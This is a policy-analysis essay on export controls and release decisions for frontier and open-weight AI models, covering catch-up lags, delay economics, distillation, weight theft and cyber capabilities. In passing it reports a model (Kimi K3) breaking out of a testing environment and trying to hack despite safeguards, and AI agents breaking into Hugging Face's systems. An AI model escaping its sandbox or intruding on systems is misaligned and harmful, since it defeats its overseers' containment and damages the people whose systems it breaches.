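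The two powers also give governments influence over different companies. A state can use export controls only on goods and technology already within its reach, and Europe has few frontier models to withhold. Europe can use its market power over any foreign developer that wants European customers, but it cannot make a developer supply them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, the Commission had no legal means of restoring Europeans' access.

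The Commission's power is too new to have been used much, but Italy's privacy regulator has used a similar one. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek, whose app had just disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves.

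Commercial interests shaped the Act before it passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should mostly regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France was thinking partly of Mistral, which had lobbied against strict rules. The final Act did not adopt their proposal, but it exempts many open models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese export thresholds.

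### Britain's licences and its testing institute

British export controls are based on the Export Control Act 2002. The Business and Trade Secretary licenses dual-use items as well as arms, and sending a controlled file abroad electronically counts as a transfer. In April 2024 the government added quantum computers and some chip technology to its control list, but not general-purpose AI models.

Adding model weights to the export control list would cause an immediate problem for Google DeepMind, which does much of its research in London. The company might need a licence to send its own model to Google's computers in California. Ministers could issue a general licence for the United States, but then the control would not restrict exports to the model's largest and most likely destination.

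The 2002 Act deals with publication more directly than American law does. Ministers may not use it to restrict scientific communication, or making information available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. This protects open release, because a minister who wanted to stop a British developer from publishing dangerous weights would have to show why no milder measure would work.

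Britain has acted under another law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers the acquisition of sensitive companies and assets. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Like the Chinese review of Manus, this decision concerned who would own or control a technology, and neither law would have let officials stop a public release.

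The AI Security Institute, which found the most striking evidence about Mythos, cannot stop a model's export or release either. It belongs to the science and technology department and has no role in granting export licences. It does not need the developer's permission to examine a model whose weights are public. Such work needs care, since Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of the institute's testing environment during one test.

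The institute depends on American companies for early access to the strongest models, and the government wants their investment. Around President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. A compulsory licence could put both the access and the investment at risk. The investment may not explain why Britain has no veto, though, because a British veto would not stop a company from releasing a model in the United States.

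### Whether one state's restriction can hold

Restricting a finished model achieves much less once another country permits the release of a similar one, as China did with Kimi K3 weeks after the June order. The restricting country benefits only while the available alternative is worse than the model it restricted.

Restrictions on what developers need to build a model have worked better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. These estimates come from unnamed people, and Moonshot has an interest in appearing harmed by the rule, but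 they are plausible because China has no equal substitute for the American chips.

Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The American rule covers advanced chips in European data centres, so the United States needs European operators to comply with it but does not need a matching European law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed the 2013 controls on intrusion software, would be the obvious place to negotiate a common rule, but its control list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. It decides by consensus, and its members include Russia but not China. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have found it very hard to agree on new controls, so Britain, the United States and others have adopted matching national rules on quantum computers and chip technology outside the group. They could do the same for weights if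 they agreed on which models to cover.

In 2023, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow it are expected to test models and report on risks, but it has no guidance on when a government should block an export.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement in September. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though Beijing's version of the text calls the subject AI rather than "super intelligence". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share practices for testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*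 reported.

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The published terms do not commit either government to hold back a model or to consult the other before a release. The incident channel could help after a model causes harm across a border, but the model's weights may already be public by then.

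## What cheap copying does to an export decision

The cost of making another copy largely determines what a government can still do after it approves an export. The United States and China, for example, cannot use the channel they agreed on for reporting AI incidents to recall published model weights.

### Aircraft, chips, weights and access compared

| | Fighter aircraft | AI chips | Closed weights sent to a customer | Hosted access | Open weights |
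|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Tens of millions of dollars and a production line | Tens of thousands of dollars and an advanced factory | Almost nothing for anyone who has the file | The user never receives a copy | Almost nothing |
| What officials can count | Every aircraft | Every chip, though they inspect few | Authorised copies only | Accounts and requests | Downloads from the original site, but no later copies |
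| Dependence on the seller after delivery | Parts, training and data files | Little, until the buyer wants newer chips | Little, until the buyer wants a newer model | Complete | None |
| Recall | The seller can stop support and let the fleet decay | The seller can refuse later orders | Only if the holder cooperates and made no secret copy | Within hours | Impossible |
| End-use checks | Visits to bases | Visits and questions to data-centre operators | Audits of the holder's computers | The provider can watch requests and close accounts | None that cover every user |

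A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about two terabytes. A one-gigabit internet connection can carry that in under five hours. Running such a model takes expensive servers, but smaller models soon match its performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

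Hosted access gives the seller more control than an aircraft sale does, because a user who loses access can no longer run the model. Its weak point is that a spy can open an account under a false name. The provider also has to do the checking, and Reddie points out that companies acting as gatekeepers have commercial incentives that may conflict with public aims. The seller loses all this control if someone posts the weights online.

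### What a delay buys

Suppose a government withholds a model for 12 months to keep it from attackers. During that time someone else may obtain an equivalent by independent work, imitation or theft, and the restriction then protects nobody. Let r be the monthly rate at which this happens, and assume that it stays constant. The probability that nobody has caught up after t months is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that probability over T months gives the average number of protected months:

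(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The mean catch-up time is 1/r. Take 180 months for a complex weapon and 6 months for an AI model.

| | Mean catch-up time | Protected months out of 12 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex weapon | 180 months | 11.6 | 12 ÷ 11.6 = 1.03 |
| AI model | 6 months | 5.2 | 12 ÷ 5.2 = 2.3 |

Withholding causes losses every month, such as missed sales and the good that users would have done with the model. These losses continue for all 12 months, even after a rival has caught up. The restriction breaks even when the harm it prevents in each protected month, times the number of protected months, equals the monthly loss times 12. The harm prevented in each protected month therefore has to be only 1.03 times the monthly loss for the weapon, but 2.3 times for the AI model.

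Shortening a restriction can make it worthwhile. Another month is worth adding only if the harm averted, multiplied by the chance that nobody has caught up, exceeds the cost. If the harm averted is twice the cost, that condition holds for about 4.2 months for the AI model and for more than ten years for the weapon. If officials watched for rivals and lifted the restriction as soon as one caught up, the cost would end with the protection. They would then break even in both cases when the harm averted equaled the cost. This is a good reason to put review dates in an order, and the June letter to Anthropic had none.

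The numbers are invented, although six months is close to recent estimates for AI. A constant rate describes theft, which can happen on any day, better than training, which takes months. If every rival needed exactly six months, the ratio for the AI model would be 2. The formula leaves out partial catch-up, harm that arrives in one large attack, and the chance that a restriction makes rivals work harder.

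### How long catching up takes

Most estimates of how far open models lag compare the best open model with the best closed ones. Epoch AI did this using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the test scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average gap was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

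The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated a longer gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using a formula in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

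Open models trail the frontier in hacking by an estimated four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open model, released in June, matched an American model from February on cyber tasks and one from December overall. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, though Barry's tests differed from AISI's.

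A mean lag of four months would raise the break-even ratio for a 12-month restriction to 3.2, and a mean lag of eight months would lower it to 1.9. But these studies measure the lag behind models that companies had mostly released, and rivals may need longer to match a model they have never been able to use. A hostile government might need less time, because it could use a closed model of its own that the studies don't include.

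The lag also does not show how dangerous the next open models will be. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened practice network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders and a router error that made the attack easier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so an open model would do as well in March or April 2027 if the six-to-seven-month lag held. But AISI warns that past gaps do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

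### Imitation and theft

Developers can improve a model a great deal by training it on another model's answers. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller open models trained on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. A 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests, and it did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

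An earlier experiment had much weaker results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks the copied answers did not cover. Imitation seems to work best when the copier starts with a good model and collects many answers of the right kind.

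Some companies appear to have tried this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. Neither accuser is neutral, since Anthropic competes with these companies and Kratsios speaks for a government that restricts them.

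K3's test results fit the accusation but do not prove it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Anthropic's safeguards block much of the hacking work tested, so copied answers would contain few examples of it. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent less effort on hacking.

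There is much less public evidence about theft. The best-known leaks of weights came from people who were allowed to have them. A researcher given access to Meta's LLaMA probably posted it in 2023, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an early Mistral model in January 2024. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, but the case did not involve a model's weights. No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed. This is weak reassurance, because a spy agency that stole them would keep quiet.

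The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to attacking the hardware supply chain. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. The January 2025 rule on weights put strict conditions on any connection that could carry all of a model's weights out within six months. For the two-terabyte model, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

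### Publishing, waiting or hosting first

The delay calculation assumes that a government can reverse its decision. Publication can't be undone, so it may be worth waiting to learn more first. In a simple two-period example, a model is dangerous with probability p, and a test at the end of the first period shows whether it is.

| Decision | Expected value | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 − 100p | 10 | 25 |
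| Wait for the test, then publish if the model is safe | 15(1 − p) | 12 | 14.25 |
| Host the model first, then publish if it is safe | 10 + 15(1 − p) − 30p | 16 | 22.75 |

An open model brings benefits of 15 in each of two periods, so publishing now brings 30. If the model is dangerous, it also does harm of 100, because nobody can withdraw it. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. It brings 15 in the second period if the model is safe, which has probability 1 − p, and nothing if the model is dangerous and the developer has to withhold it.

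Hosting brings 10 in the first period, less than publication would, because users cannot adapt the model or run it on their own computers. If the test shows that the model is safe, the developer publishes it and gains another 15. If the model is dangerous, its users cause harm of 30 before the developer switches it off.

If the chance of danger is 20 percent, hosting first is best and immediate publication is worst, but at 5 percent immediate publication is best. Hosting first and immediate publication are equally good when 30 − 100p = 25 − 45p, which gives p = 5/55, or about 0.09. Above one third, waiting is better than both, because even one period of hosted use is too risky.

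These numbers are invented too, and the result depends on them. If rivals had already published something similar, publication would add less harm, as the argument about marginal risk implies. If both harms were cut to 40 percent of their size, publication would be worth 22 at p = 0.2, compared with 19.6 for hosting. The example also assumes a perfect test. If the test passed one dangerous model in five, and publishing that model then did the full harm of 100, hosting and waiting would each be worth 3.4 less at p = 0.2. Hosting would still be better than publication, but waiting would not. The example also leaves out theft and distillation during the hosted period, and the possibility that a model benefits some people and harms others.

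Two Chinese companies have hosted models before publishing their weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 and let selected security partners use the model first. Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 online before publishing the weights. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them, the British and American institutes reported that K3 had completed the same 32-step attack as Mythos in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to hack. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released the weights anyway. Moonshot could fairly say that K3 was well behind the best closed models. But the calculation assumes that a bad test result stops publication, and neither institute had the power to block the release.

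### Whether a short lead is enough

A lead of a few months may be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and the company's own improvements in steering models and filtering out false reports.

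A wider comparison supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media summary of a study of 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos. These firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 percent more when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is more believable because large firms are more alike. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and the study counted flaws disclosed, not attacks prevented.

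Finding a flaw helps users only once they install the repair. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a repair before the update reaches anyone's computer. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. A burst of repairs therefore also helps attackers find flaws to exploit.

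If the catch-up time averages six months and the rate is constant, the lead lasts at least three months in about 61 percent of cases and at least six in 37 percent. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but may not be enough for a hospital that has to test each patch on old equipment. In October 2026, many serious flaws became public within days, an episode some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that security responders were under strain and thinks it "seems like the system working". He may be right about the responders, but more people looking for flaws will not help an organisation that already has more patches than it can install.

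### Defenders and customers left outside

A restriction also keeps the model from defenders who are not on the list. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off many more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, because a company full of AI engineers can deploy an open model much faster than a hospital can.

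Giving trusted partners early access partly solves this problem. It reduces the monthly harm from withholding, because partners can start repairs while most attackers still have to wait. In the delay example, if partner access halved that harm, a 12-month restriction would break even if the harm it averted were only about 1.2 times the original harm from withholding. But the first partners were mostly large companies that already had strong security teams, and each added partner gives outsiders another chance to get in, as happened with Mythos in April.

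Customers who cannot get a restricted model may also buy from someone else, as American software companies warned during the encryption dispute. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley while Fable and Mythos were offline. In November the testing company Vals reported that a DeepSeek model had met 73 percent of its goals in attacks on simulated networks, compared with 81 percent for a restricted OpenAI model. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

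The gap was wider in the harder of the two Vals scenarios, in which the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. A bank looking for subtle flaws therefore still has a reason to wait for the restricted model, but a law firm that only wants help with contracts doesn't, and it may never come back after it switches. A provider that hosts its model can keep such customers by restricting only the dangerous abilities. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, only to selected customers.
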